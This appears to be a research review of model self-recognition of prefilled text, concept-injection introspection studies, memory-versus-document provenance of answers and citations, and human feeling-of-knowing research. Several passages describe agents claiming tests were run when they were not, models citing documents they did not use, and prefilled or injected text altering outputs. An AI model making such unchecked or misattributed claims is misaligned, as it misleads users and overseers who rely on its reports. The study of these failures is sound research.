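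G. and Lindsey interpret the cached entries as holding the model's intention. A simpler explanation is that the entries hold the user's request. The swap replaces all the information that later tokens can read from the user's tokens, at every layer, including which words the user wrote. The conversation then looks to the model as if the user had asked about haggis. An answer about pizza would seem out of place and "Haggis is" would seem natural, even if the model had never stored an intention.

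Relevance alone explains less well why Llama flags "Haggis is" before the swap, since haggis is a food. But "Haggis is" is an abrupt way to answer "Think of a food". In a sample answer to a similar request, Llama begins by announcing which concept it has chosen. The instructions also tell the model to look for odd phrasing and changes of style, so it could be comparing the style of the opening with the request. Lindsey's injection separates these possibilities better because it changes activations partway through the model while leaving the sentence legible.

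Separate evidence suggests that Llama settles on a topic early. When G. and Lindsey sampled 50 answers to each open-ended request, the instruction-trained model's answers were concentrated on far fewer topics than those of the base model, the version before that training. A strong preference for one food makes it plausible that the model intends to name it, but doesn't show where the model stores that intention or whether the verdict depends on it.

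### Whether the model only recomputes what was likely

A skeptic can say that a model denies intending to say "bread" because the word is improbable, and that estimating probabilities is what language models do. Lindsey agrees that some estimate of likelihood must be involved, but disagrees with the skeptic about what the model uses to make it.

One signal a model might use is a token's surprise, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave the token beforehand. If the model had given "bread" a probability of 0.001, its surprise would be about 6.9, compared with 0.7 for a word with a probability of 0.5. G. and Lindsey found that Llama represents the surprise of each incoming token, and that pushing its activations toward the pattern for high surprise makes its next predictions less certain. This could help explain their finding that Llama and four other models each predict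 more confidently when reading their own replies than when reading the others' replies.

The verdict on prefills doesn't seem to be based on the same signal. At each layer, the researchers calculated how the swap changed what attention delivered to later tokens. They split this change into a part along the directions for surprise and entropy (the spread of the model's predictions) and a remainder. Adding only the first part did not change the verdict, while adding only the remainder had the full effect of the swap. So the model isn't just looking up how surprising each word was when it appeared, though it might still estimate likelihood using directions that the researchers did not identify.

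When a text comes without its original conversation, the model has no earlier activations to consult, so recomputation is a much better explanation. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) showed the same Llama model one-sentence news summaries and asked whether it had written them. For summaries it had written, the model gave a probability of 0.85 to 0.88. It was about as confident that it had written its base model's summaries, apparently because it took them for text it could have written.

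G. also had Llama write summaries as various characters, then asked it about them in its normal role as an assistant. The probability that it claimed the summaries as its own was 0.89 for the librarian's and 0.05 for the pirate's. Across 22 characters, the more its uncertainty when reading a text exceeded its uncertainty when playing the character who wrote it, the less likely it was to claim the text (a correlation of -0.81).

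Even here, predictability can't explain everything. Llama predicts famous texts such as the Declaration of Independence very confidently but still denies having written them, perhaps because it recognizes them. A model evidently has several ways to judge whether words are its own, and which one it uses probably depends on what is available.

### Attempts to replicate concept injection

Most of the follow-up work concerns Lindsey's other test, in which the model must detect an injected thought, and the results are mixed. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) reproduced the 20% success rate on Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model, but the rate fell sharply when the question was reworded slightly. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* tested a far larger model and reports no successes in 400 trials. That experiment used only two concepts and ran the model at reduced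 numerical precision, so it is weak evidence against the ability in general.

A more basic criticism is that injection may just disrupt the model's answers in general. *Introspection or entropy?* tested 14 open models and found that, on average, injecting a concept pushes them toward "yes" on unrelated questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, about as much as on the question about injected thoughts. When the correct answer was "yes", injection tended to push them toward "no". Injection seems to make the model less confident in whatever it would have answered. A researcher replied that these tests kept the injection on while the model answered. The researcher's own related experiment switched it off first, and the model could still identify the concept.

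This criticism is weaker against the prefill experiment. If injection merely made Claude less sure that "bread" was an accident, injecting the pattern for an unrelated word, or injecting after the prefill, should have worked about as well, but neither did. The critic accepts that some models use earlier internal states to judge whether a prefilled reply was theirs.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that, in two large open models, detecting an injection is separate from identifying its content, so a model can detect that something is unusual and then make up what it was. That kind of detection could not produce Lindsey's prefill result, which depends on the injected word matching the prefilled one.

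A model may also register an injection without reporting it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) removed the directions in a model's activations that are associated with refusing requests. Detection of injected concepts rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Something connected with refusal had apparently been keeping the model from reporting what it registered.

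### Prefills in ordinary conversations and agent tasks

Experiments without any injection show how well models recognize text they did not write. For *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,527 harmless either-or questions, such as whether one prefers indie games or blockbusters. They kept those on which a model gave the same answer under seven wordings, then inserted text arguing for the other answer into the model's reasoning, its reply or an earlier turn. When asked afterwards whether any of its text had come from someone else, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 9% to 35% of these insertions, depending on where they were, and raised no false alarms. Under the most favorable prompting, it detected 95% of the insertions into its reasoning.

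In 28% of cases where the researchers inserted an invented earlier turn, Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference without calling the turn foreign. When they wrote the start of its reply, it more often did the opposite, calling the text foreign but going along with it, also in 28% of cases. Different cues seem to drive the two reactions. A mismatch in style mostly affected whether models called the text foreign, while a mismatch with their preferences mostly affected whether they went back to their usual answer.

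In a further test with replaced turns in ordinary conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 could tell original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80 when asked. When the researchers only asked models to continue, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. They may still react internally. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that lists the words a model's activations dispose it to say. When a prefill makes a model act against its preferences, the word "BUT" appears in that list. However, the model could be reacting to the text's content rather than its authorship.

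In agent tasks, the cues can mislead models. Wang and colleagues showed models trajectories from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and asked whether they had written the assistant's turns. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim a trajectory as their own if it had solved the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost all of them, including most of its own successful ones. Opus 4.5 did better than the others, but its explanations mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to GPT-5.2's messages, and removing the tags changed its answers. A model's claim to have done some work may therefore depend on whether the work succeeded or how the messages were formatted.

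### Meaning to say it and having checked it

Lindsey's experiment and the swaps in Llama show that a model's internal states can affect whether it judges words to be its own. Llama's verdict depends on comparing the reply with something stored at the user's tokens, and changing what is stored changes the verdict. We would need this kind of causal evidence to show that a model has a signal for what it has checked, but the comparison found here is about authorship rather than checking.

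Suppose an agent writes "I ran the tests and they pass" without having run anything. The agent intended to write that sentence, so comparing its words with its intention would find nothing wrong. The match might even be closest for the least reliable claims. After Claude had written "running" in many babysitting recaps, for example, it was probably more prepared to write "running" next than any other word. Conversely, if someone inserts an accurate report of tests that the agent did run, the agent may correctly say it didn't intend to write the sentence, even though the claim has been checked.

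Under either account of how a model recognizes its words, recognizing them does not show whether the model checked the claim they make. A stored intention indicates what the model was going to say, and a recomputed likelihood indicates what it would probably have said. An agent can be strongly disposed to say that the tests pass because it has just read their output, or because reports of finished work usually end that way.

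A checking signal could conceivably work in a similar way, by comparing a claim with activations stored at a tool's output instead of at the user's request. G. and Lindsey did not test models in agent tasks, where a model's own text alternates with files and tool results, and they don't know how recognition behaves there. Agreement between the claim and the output would also not be enough to show that the model had checked the claim, since the output of the test suite that never calls `load_all` agrees with the claim that the function is gone.

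## Whether an answer came from memory or from a document

A model can recognize a sentence as its own and still give no sign of where the fact in it came from. An agent that searches the web before answering may take its answer from a page it found, or it may already have the answer in its weights and write the same words whatever the page contains. Researchers call what a model can answer from its weights parametric knowledge, and what it takes from the text in its context contextual knowledge. An internal signal that separates the two would track where an answer came from, which is closely related to whether the agent checked it but not the same thing.

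### Probes trained on contradictions

*Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024), an early attempt, used prompts that contradict what a model has learned. The researchers first had a model complete a phrase such as "Harare is the capital city of" and recorded its answer, Zimbabwe. They then picked a wrong answer to which the model assigned a very low probability, such as Florida. The final prompt stated that Harare is the capital city of Florida and repeated the original phrase for the model to complete. The researchers labeled the answer contextual if the model wrote "Florida" and parametric if it wrote "Zimbabwe". They discarded all other answers.

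The researchers then trained a linear probe to predict the label from the model's activations. They tested it on kinds of fact that were missing from the probe's training data, with equal numbers of both labels, so guessing would score 50%. The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, at the words that express the relation ("capital city of"). At the first token of the prompt, before any contradiction, the probes scored about 50%, as expected.

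The label records which of two competing answers the model gave, so a probe could predict it from how firmly the model associates Harare with Zimbabwe, or from whether the model has detected that the statement is false. Tighidet and colleagues found that models kept to their memory more often when the subject was common in training data, so a measure of the subject's familiarity would also help predict the label. The test on the first token does not fully rule this out, because the first token of a long name often fails to identify the subject. The model's behavior is just as ambiguous. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) points out that a model that answers correctly despite a false document may have detected the conflict, ignored the document or relied on memory.

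A model that gives the contextual answer, "Florida", may be copying a pattern more than relying on a fact it has read. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which reuses these prompts, explains that they repeat a phrase to trigger the model's induction mechanism, its tendency to continue a repeated phrase the way it continued before.

Results from conflict prompts therefore reflect both where an answer came from and how the model resolved a disagreement. Much of what an agent reads agrees with its memory or concerns something it never learned, so there is no disagreement to resolve. Tighidet and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only contradictions and found a correlation rather than a mechanism.

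### One source at a time

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, removed the contradiction. They built a dataset called AttriWiki, in which only one source can supply each answer. For each model they tested, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Take a passage from Wikipedia and choose a name in it, such as Mary Shelley in a passage about *Frankenstein*.
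2. Test whether the model can produce the name without seeing it. There are three tests: a direct question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage cut off just before the name. One success is enough to count the name as known.
3. If the model knows the name, remove every mention of it, so that the model has to use its weights. If the model doesn't know the name, leave it in and remove a different name, so that both kinds of passage have a gap.
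4. Add a sentence that leads up to the name, such as "The author of the novel *Frankenstein* is named", and let the model finish it.
5. Save the model's activations as it answers, and train a probe to tell the two kinds of answer apart.

This gave between 24,000 and 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers did not split passages from the same article between the training and test data. The best probes read the activations at the last token of the name and reached a macro-F1 of 0.96. Linear probes that read the first generated token reached 0.91 to 0.92.

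Even with names removed, a passage's wording could indicate whether the model knew the name, so Brink and colleagues also trained two classifiers on the passages alone. These scored between 0.65 and 0.67. Passages about names the model knew contained more general words, such as those for countries, while the others had more phrases like "born in". Wording is therefore a weak predictor, much weaker than the activations.

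A short program that searched the passage for the model's answer would do far better than either text classifier. It would be right almost every time, because in AttriWiki the name appears in the passage when the answer is contextual and is absent when it is parametric. The probe's score shows that the activations contain information about the answer's source, but not that they contain more than the transcript does.

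In this design, the model also answers from memory whenever it can recall the name and from the document only when it can't, so a probe could score well by detecting familiar names. Brink and colleagues tested for such shortcuts with SQuAD, a set of questions about paragraphs. They used questions that a model could already answer without the paragraph.

| What the paragraph contained | Result |
|---|---|
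| Nothing relevant to the question | Probe classified 92% of answers as coming from memory |
| The words of the answer, in an unrelated context | Linear probe was right 72.4% of the time; a small neural network, 54.1% |
| The information needed to answer | Probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the paragraph |

The model could answer from memory in every row, so a probe that only detected familiar facts would have labeled every row as memory. The last row rules out that explanation. A probe that only checked whether the answer's words were in the paragraph would produce something like the first and last rows but fail in the middle one. The linear probe was wrong in the middle row about a quarter of the time, so it seems to respond partly to the presence of the answer and partly to something more. The neural network did slightly better than the linear probe on AttriWiki, but it evidently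 relied much more on whether the answer appeared in the paragraph.

The linear probe also transferred to other data without retraining. Its accuracy was at least 0.92 on SQuAD questions that the models could answer only from the paragraph, and at least 0.95 on WebQuestions, which has no paragraphs. These results slightly overstate the probe's ability, because each dataset contains only one kind of answer, and the probe could have scored this well just by detecting whether there was a paragraph. The 92% in the table makes it unlikely that the probe did only that.

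A more demanding test used Tighidet and colleagues' contradictory prompts. The AttriWiki probe had never seen a contradiction in training, but it reached a macro-F1 of 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probe that Tighidet and colleagues had designed for the task. Whether a model answers from memory or from the document when the two conflict therefore apparently depends partly on something that also marks the source when there is no conflict. However, the AttriWiki probe's score on Mistral-7B fell to 0.37 for facts about companies and their products, which AttriWiki barely covers.

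Brink and colleagues also found more errors when the probe indicated that a model had used the wrong source. Errors rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on an irrelevant paragraph for a question that required memory, and by about 30% when it relied on memory for a question that required the paragraph. These are relative increases, so an error rate of 20% would become 34% or 26%. Many answers were still wrong when the model used the right source.

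### Changing a date in the passages

In ordinary use, a model often has both its memory and documents to draw on. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for relevant passages, and the model answers from them and cites them. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) developed a test for this situation, called counterfactual value substitution, in *Cited but Unused*.

One of their questions was when the Seljuk Empire began and ended. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered that it began in 1037, a date that also appeared in the retrieved passages. The researchers replaced 1037 with 1866 throughout the passages, including their titles, and asked again. The model still answered 1037 and cited two of the passages, even though that date was no longer in the prompt. The date must have come from the model's weights.

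The same model behaved differently when the researchers changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967 in the passages. It answered that Apple released the phone on June 29, 1967. This answer is false, but it correctly counts as contextual because it changed with the passages.

The researchers left out any value that appeared in the question and usually discarded answers that gave neither the original value nor the false one. The table shows their results for 800 questions per model.

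| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these with a citation | Share of claims from passages with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Larger Qwen models answered from memory more often, though most of the evidence comes from the smallest and largest models. Model family mattered at least as much as size, since Llama's rate was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. The four larger models attached citations to claims from memory about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation barely helped a reader tell the two apart.

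The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one. With Qwen2.5-7B, 4.6% of claims came from memory when the date was 2 to 5 years off, 8.2% at the default of 18 to 40 years, and 16.3% at 120 to 200 years. A model is more likely to reject a date that makes no sense. Abbas and colleagues accept that they are partly measuring resistance to contradicting evidence, so the substitution brings back the conflict that AttriWiki was built to avoid.

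In their first version, they changed the dates in the passages but not in the titles, so a model could read "2016" in a title and appear to remember it. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

In 140 cases, about a quarter of its records, the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave both the false value and the one from its memory, with a warning that the source seemed wrong. Asked when the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it gave the planted year, 2029, and added that this could be an error in the information provided. Abbas and colleagues count these answers as contextual. Without them, the share of claims from memory would rise from 13.3% to 20%.

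### Citations added after the answer

A model can cite a document that supports its answer even when the answer came from memory. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that already knows the capital of Germany, finds a document that agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but it is not faithful because the answer did not depend on the document. Such citations are called post-rationalized.

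Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, showed that a few copied words can change which document a model cites. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied four words of its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

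On three sets of questions about Wikipedia, between 9% and 15% of citations moved to the passage with the planted words. Three search agents built from the same model and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better. The test shows that overlapping words can redirect a citation, but the answer may not have come from memory. The model could have taken it from the article on Ledger both times and then cited the wrong passage.

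Research on a model's internals supports the same conclusion. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B to find what makes the model add a citation. They asked it questions such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that stated the answer and once with an irrelevant document, and swapped activations between the two runs. Whether the model added a citation depended heavily on whether it had matched the word "Uganda" in the question to the same word in the document. The activations at the answer itself were not among the main influences. When the researchers amplified the parts involved in citing by 20%, the model supplied more than 90% of the citations it had previously left out, while its answers barely changed.

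The mechanism for citing thus seems to depend more on matching names than on any use of the document. Whether an agent says "verified" could conceivably depend on something equally shallow, such as a nearby tool result that mentions the same function.

The usual way to verify a citation is to have a separate classifier judge whether the cited passage entails the claim, meaning that the claim must be true if the passage is. When Abbas and colleagues used this method to identify whether a claim came from memory or from the passages, it performed at about chance, with AUROCs from 0.45 to 0.55 across six models. They explain that a model answering from memory cites a passage that agrees with its answer, so the passage supports the claim either way.

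That is a good explanation for ordinary passages, but it does not fit the edited ones very well. After the edit, none of the passages that Qwen2.5-7B cited for its 35 claims from memory contained the date it gave. The classifier still rated those claims as better supported, on average, than the claims that did come from the passages. It must have missed that the dates did not match. A better classifier, or a plain search for the date, would catch these claims in the experiment, but neither would help much in normal use, where the passage does contain the date the model remembers.

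### What a model knew and what it used

Abbas and colleagues had more success comparing the model's predictions with and without the passages. If a model gives the date "1037" a probability of 0.90 without the passages and 0.95 with them, it probably already had the date in memory. If the probability rises from 0.01 to 0.95, the date probably came from the passages. The researchers measured such changes in several ways, including how much the passages narrow the spread of the model's predictions.

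The best of these comparisons, which look only at the token where the date appears, had a mean AUROC of 0.79 across the six models. Averaging over the whole sentence lowered the mean to about 0.70 or less, because most of the other words carry no information about where the date came from. Removing one passage at a time did worse still, at about 0.61, since the remaining passages often contain the same date. With the passages present and no comparison, the model's confidence in the date was no better than chance for five of the six models, because a model that has just read a date is confident of it whether or not it also remembered it.

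An AUROC of 0.79 is still too low for flagging individual claims. Claims from memory are rare, so even the best detector was right in at most 45% of the cases it flagged. A deployed detector would also have to locate the doubtful number itself, which lowered the AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B from 0.76 to 0.67.

The deeper difficulty is that the comparison measures what the model knew. The claims of Qwen2.5-7B show how this differs from what it used:

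| Could the model give the value without the passages? | Claims | Repeated the original value after the edit | Followed the edited passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 220 | 29 (13%) | 191 |
| No | 205 | 6 (3%) | 199 |

Having memorized a value made the model more than four times as likely to repeat it after the edit, but the model still followed the passages for most memorized values. Among the 220 memorized values, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.65, so much of its success came from separating memorized values from the others.

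A model can also switch between answering from memory and answering from a document while its knowledge stays the same. *RAG-Stress* (2026) takes questions that a model answers correctly on its own, then supplies a document with one statement altered to support a wrong answer. Whether the model adopts the wrong answer depends on how strictly the instructions tell it to follow the document and on where the altered statement appears in the text, neither of which changes the model's weights.

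*Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) proposes crediting a correct answer to retrieval only if the model could not have answered correctly without the evidence and the evidence changed its answer. This strict standard would avoid guessing whether the model used the document. An answer the model already knew can never meet it, even if the model copied that answer from the page, so the standard leaves the source of such answers undecided.

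### When memory and the document agree

The 0.96 from AttriWiki and the 0.79 from *Cited but Unused* come from different measures on different data and, more importantly, the two studies detect different things, so the figures are not competing estimates of how well one can detect an answer's source. Brink and colleagues' probe distinguishes situations in which only one source, memory or a document, was available. In Abbas and colleagues' comparison, the model has both, and the label comes from what the model does once the researchers have made them disagree.

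Neither study establishes whether a probe on hidden states (the activations inside the model) can identify which source the model used when memory and the document give the same answer. Brink and colleagues ran their probe in that situation and got the 87.1%, but they had no independent evidence of which source the model had used, so the figure describes the probe's output, not its accuracy. Abbas and colleagues had behavioral labels but tested only signals from the model's output probabilities. They say they did not run methods that read attention or hidden states. Researchers have tested probes on labeled cases with both sources present only when the sources contradicted each other, as in Tighidet and colleagues' prompts.

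A next experiment would run the AttriWiki probe on Abbas and colleagues' answers from before the edit and see whether it predicts which ones survive. The test would be most informative for values the model already knew. Much of the material already exists, because the two studies used closely related versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Results from another method suggest that the probe's 87.1% needs this kind of test. Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025), in *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, studied activations while a model explained its answer. They learned two perpendicular directions, one for memory and one for context. Earlier work had used a single direction running from memory to context, which cannot represent both contributing at once. When the sources conflicted, the activations leaned toward context as the model approached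 its answer. When the sources agreed, they leaned toward memory, whereas Brink and colleagues' probe classified most such answers as contextual. Both findings could be right, because the tasks differ and the researchers read the activations at different points, but it is hard to tell without an independent label.

An answer may also have no single source. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* traced facts through a model's layers and found that those from memory and those from context travel through distinct sets of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. When the two agree, their contributions add up. Consistent with this, *FACTUM* (2026), a method for detecting wrong citations in long answers, found that strong activity in the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store many of their facts,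 helps a model cite correctly. If memory and the document both support "1037", the model may have used both.

### Reading a document and checking a claim

Even a perfect detector of where an answer came from would not show whether the agent had checked anything. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, gave 27 models multiple-choice questions, some with a short statement from a document or a user supporting one answer. When a model had been wrong and the statement was right, the model adopted the right answer 78% to 90% of the time on average, depending on the dataset and the source. When the model had been right and the statement was wrong, it kept its answer only 31% to 41% of the time. Most of the models trusted documents somewhat more than users, but they accepted right and wrong statements alike and did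 little to test the answers they took from the context.

The date substitution can also be seen as a test of whether reading the passages counts as checking the answer. When Qwen2.5-7B repeats 1037 whatever date the passages give, reading them could not have corrected a wrong answer. Its citation is then no better evidence of checking than a passing test suite that never calls `load_all`.

When the model follows the passages to 1866, its reading can at least change its answer, so it has checked which date the passages give. It has checked when the Seljuk Empire began only if whoever wrote the passages would have given a different date had the empire begun in a different year. Similarly, the README that Claude repeated to the researcher was only as reliable as the colleague who wrote it.

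An agent can also check a claim that began in its weights. For example, it might recall that version 3 dropped `load_all` and then confirm this in the source code. Even a perfect provenance probe could classify that claim as coming from memory, and an unchecked claim copied from a blog post as coming from a document. A user who took "from a document" to mean "checked" would then trust the blog post's claim over the one the agent had confirmed.

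## The feeling of knowing in people

Before an agent checks what it recalls about `load_all`, it has to decide that the memory is worth checking. People make the same kind of decision, often because they feel that they do or don't know something. Psychologists call this the feeling of knowing, a judgment that one knows an answer, made before or without producing it. It is part of metamemory, which covers people's judgments about their own memory and how they use those judgments.

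### Judging an answer that won't come

*Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965) introduced the standard procedure for studying this feeling. People try to answer general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest. For each question they fail, they predict whether they would recognize the answer. Then they take a multiple-choice test on the same questions. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate. Hart argued that monitoring memory this way is useful because people often fail to retrieve what they have stored.

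Gamma can score such predictions. Imagine that one person fails 20 questions:

| Prediction | Recognized the answer | Did not recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| "I would recognize it" | 7 | 3 |
| "I would not" | 4 | 6 |

Pairing each "would" question with each "would not" question gives 100 pairs. In 42 of them (7 × 6), the person recognized only the answer they expected to recognize, and in 12 (3 × 4), only the other one. Gamma is therefore (42 − 12)/(42 + 12), or 0.56. Yes-or-no predictions produce many ties, which gamma ignores, so gamma makes the predictions look more accurate here than the AUROC of 0.65 does, which is equivalent to 0.30 on gamma's scale.

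Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984), in *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, obtained finer judgments by having people rank the questions they had missed. In the first experiment, 32 students each answered questions until they had missed 21. They then saw the missed questions three at a time and chose the one whose answer they thought they were most likely to recognize. These choices gave a ranking of all 21 questions. The average gamma between this ranking and later recognition was 0.29, and a second experiment gave 0.28. Both figures are reliably above zero but far below a perfect 1, as is usual in this research.

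The feeling of knowing may be somewhat more accurate than these figures suggest. With four options, someone who knows nothing will still be right a quarter of the time, and people can also find the answer by ruling out the others. Spellman, Bloomfield and Bjork (2008), in *Measuring Memory and Metamemory*, show that even perfect insight would not give a gamma of 1. They imagine someone who has learned 60 words, ten at each of six chances of recall from 0% to 100%, and who knows the chance for every word. This person will sometimes recall a 20% word and miss an 80% one, so gamma is roughly 0.85.

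### Monitoring and control

In an influential framework, Nelson and Narens divide metamemory into monitoring and control. Monitoring is judging the state of one's memory. Control is why that judgment matters, because it is acting on the judgment by searching further, answering, looking something up or giving up.

Search times give some evidence that people act on the feeling. In the 1984 experiments, people searched longer for answers they felt they knew, although the overall correlations were small (gammas of 0.17 and 0.12). The correlation was much stronger when they gave no answer, and absent when they gave a wrong one. Search time was not reliably related to whether they later recognized the answer. Nelson and colleagues suggest that how long people search depends on what they feel they know rather than what they actually know. But people made their judgments after the search, so a long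 search might also have strengthened the feeling.

Koriat (2000), in *The Feeling of Knowing*, places the feeling between automatic and deliberate processes. In this account, people infer that they know something without noticing the inference, then use the resulting feeling to decide what to do. If this is right, someone could decide sensibly whether to consult a reference book without being able to explain why.

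### Where the feeling comes from

On the direct-access account, people detect the answer in memory even when they can't bring it to mind. Hart proposed a version with two thresholds. Suppose an answer needs a strength of 70 to be recalled but only 40 to feel known. An answer with a strength of 55 will then feel known without coming to mind. The account easily explains why the feeling predicts recognition, but it is hard to test because nobody can measure such strengths directly.

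The cue-familiarity account holds that the feeling of knowing comes from how familiar the question is, not from the answer. Schwartz and Metcalfe tested the two accounts with word pairs in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. People had rated half of the first words for pleasantness, which made those words more familiar. They produced some of the second words themselves and read others. When people had rated the first word, they had a stronger feeling of knowing its partner but were no better at recalling it. They were better at recalling the partners they had produced themselves, though their feeling of knowing was no stronger for those words.

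On the direct-access view, a stronger answer should feel better known. A defender could reply that people recalled the most strengthened answers, which left only weak ones to judge, but that doesn't explain why rating the first word strengthened the feeling. In a further experiment with general-knowledge questions, however, exposure to the answer strengthened the feeling too, so the evidence is not entirely one-sided.

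According to Asher Koriat's accessibility account (Koriat, 1993), the feeling of knowing depends on what comes to mind as people search their memory for an answer. They may recall a first letter, a related name or a vague image, and the more they recall and the more easily, the more they feel they know the answer. They can't tell directly whether these fragments are right. Koriat (1995) argues that the feeling is usually accurate only because what people remember is usually accurate.

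This account predicts that the feeling will fail on misleading questions. Nelson and colleagues give the example of asking which Union general won the battle of Gettysburg. Many people feel that they know, but think of Grant or Sherman instead of Meade. Koriat (1995) found that for questions that tend to draw wrong answers, a stronger feeling of knowing did not go with better recognition, and sometimes went with worse. Even if people have direct access to a memory in these cases, it is the wrong memory, so that access would not indicate that they have the right answer.

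The amount that comes to mind can't fully explain the feeling of knowing either, because what comes to mind must also suggest that the person once came across the particular answer. Nelson and colleagues imagine someone who can't name Abraham Lincoln's assassin but remembers the theater, the month and the assassin's broken leg. This person will probably feel that they know the name. The same memories wouldn't make them feel that they know the assassin's shoe size.

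*The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics* (Koriat and Levy-Sadot, 2001) proposes that familiarity and accessibility both contribute to the feeling of knowing, but at different times. If a question seems unfamiliar, people have little reason to search their memory, so any fragments they might have found hardly matter. If it seems familiar enough, they search, and what they find strengthens or weakens the feeling. This explains why familiarity predicts quick judgments well in experiments, while partial recall matters more after a failed search.

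### Retrieve or calculate

The closest human parallel to an agent's choice between asserting and checking is a task in which people decide whether to recall an answer or work it out. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, gave people two-digit arithmetic problems, many of them repeatedly, so they gradually learned some of the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer and calculating it. They then had 20 seconds if they chose to calculate, but only 1.4 seconds to begin answering if they chose to retrieve, which was too little to work out a hard problem. The payments strongly favored correct retrieval.

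In the first experiment, many people chose "retrieve" for addition problems and then quickly did the sum, so the second experiment replaced addition with an invented operation called sharp, which was harder to do quickly. To calculate 24 # 36, one adds the tens digits (2 + 3) and the units digits (4 + 6), then multiplies the two sums together and then by 3, which gives 150. Training used 18 problems, half multiplication and half sharp, spread over 200 trials.

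People's choices usually matched whether they could retrieve the answer. But Reder and Ritter also included problems with the operation switched. Someone who had often seen 24 × 36 might now see 24 # 36, whose answer they had never learned. People were as likely to choose "retrieve" for these problems as for the originals. How often they had seen the parts of a problem predicted their choice better than whether they knew its answer.

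Another possible explanation is that people mistook 24 # 36 for the old problem and began to retrieve 864, the answer to 24 × 36. Their feeling would then have come from an answer, though the wrong one. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, tested this by showing some problems often but rarely letting people answer them. On about five of every seven appearances, the problem disappeared as soon as the person had chosen, so they neither worked out an answer nor saw one.

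The 20 people in the analysis knew the answers to only 9.6% of these problems on average, compared with 25.9% of the ordinary ones. Yet they were more likely to choose "retrieve" the more total time they had spent on a problem, and equally likely to choose it for both kinds of problem when that time was the same. Seeing a question repeatedly had made it feel answerable. The effect also appeared in a second experiment when people had become familiar with the problems a day earlier.

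The same researchers built a model of how this could happen. Each number and operation passes activation to the problems that contain it, divided among them. Suppose that each number occurs in two problems and × occurs in eight, and that each has 50 units to pass on in equal shares. When 24 × 36 appears, the stored problem receives 25 units from each number and about 6 from ×. When 24 # 36 appears, the stored problem 24 × 36 loses only those 6 units. The chance of choosing "retrieve" is

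$$P = N\!\left(\frac{A - T}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $A$ is the activation of the most active stored problem, $T$ is the person's threshold, $\sigma$ is the spread, which the researchers set at 45, and $N$ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. A person with an 84% chance of choosing "retrieve" for the original problem would still have a chance of about 80% for the switched one.

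The model also explains why people would judge whether they know an answer before trying to recall it. Reading the problem already activates it in memory, so the judgment takes almost no extra effort. The model accounted for 85% of the variation in Reder and Ritter's data, grouped by person and predicted chance. Much of that fit came from giving each person their own threshold, since a version with the order of its predictions scrambled still accounted for 54%.

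Brain recordings support the idea that people judge early whether they know an answer. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the task with 19 people and compared their brain responses to problems whose answers they retrieved correctly with their responses to problems they chose to calculate. The responses already differed between 180 and 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, which is earlier than the usual signs of detailed recollection. The researchers think that people first notice how easily they take in the problem. The timing fits this explanation well but doesn't by itself rule out a very early trace of the answer.

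Paynter and colleagues note that Reder uses "feeling of knowing" differently from Hart. Hart's participants judged answers they had already failed to recall, while Reder's judged whether to try recalling an answer. The arithmetic results therefore don't refute Koriat's account of what happens after a search. Reder's version is more relevant to an agent, which has to decide whether to look something up before it knows whether its memory is right.

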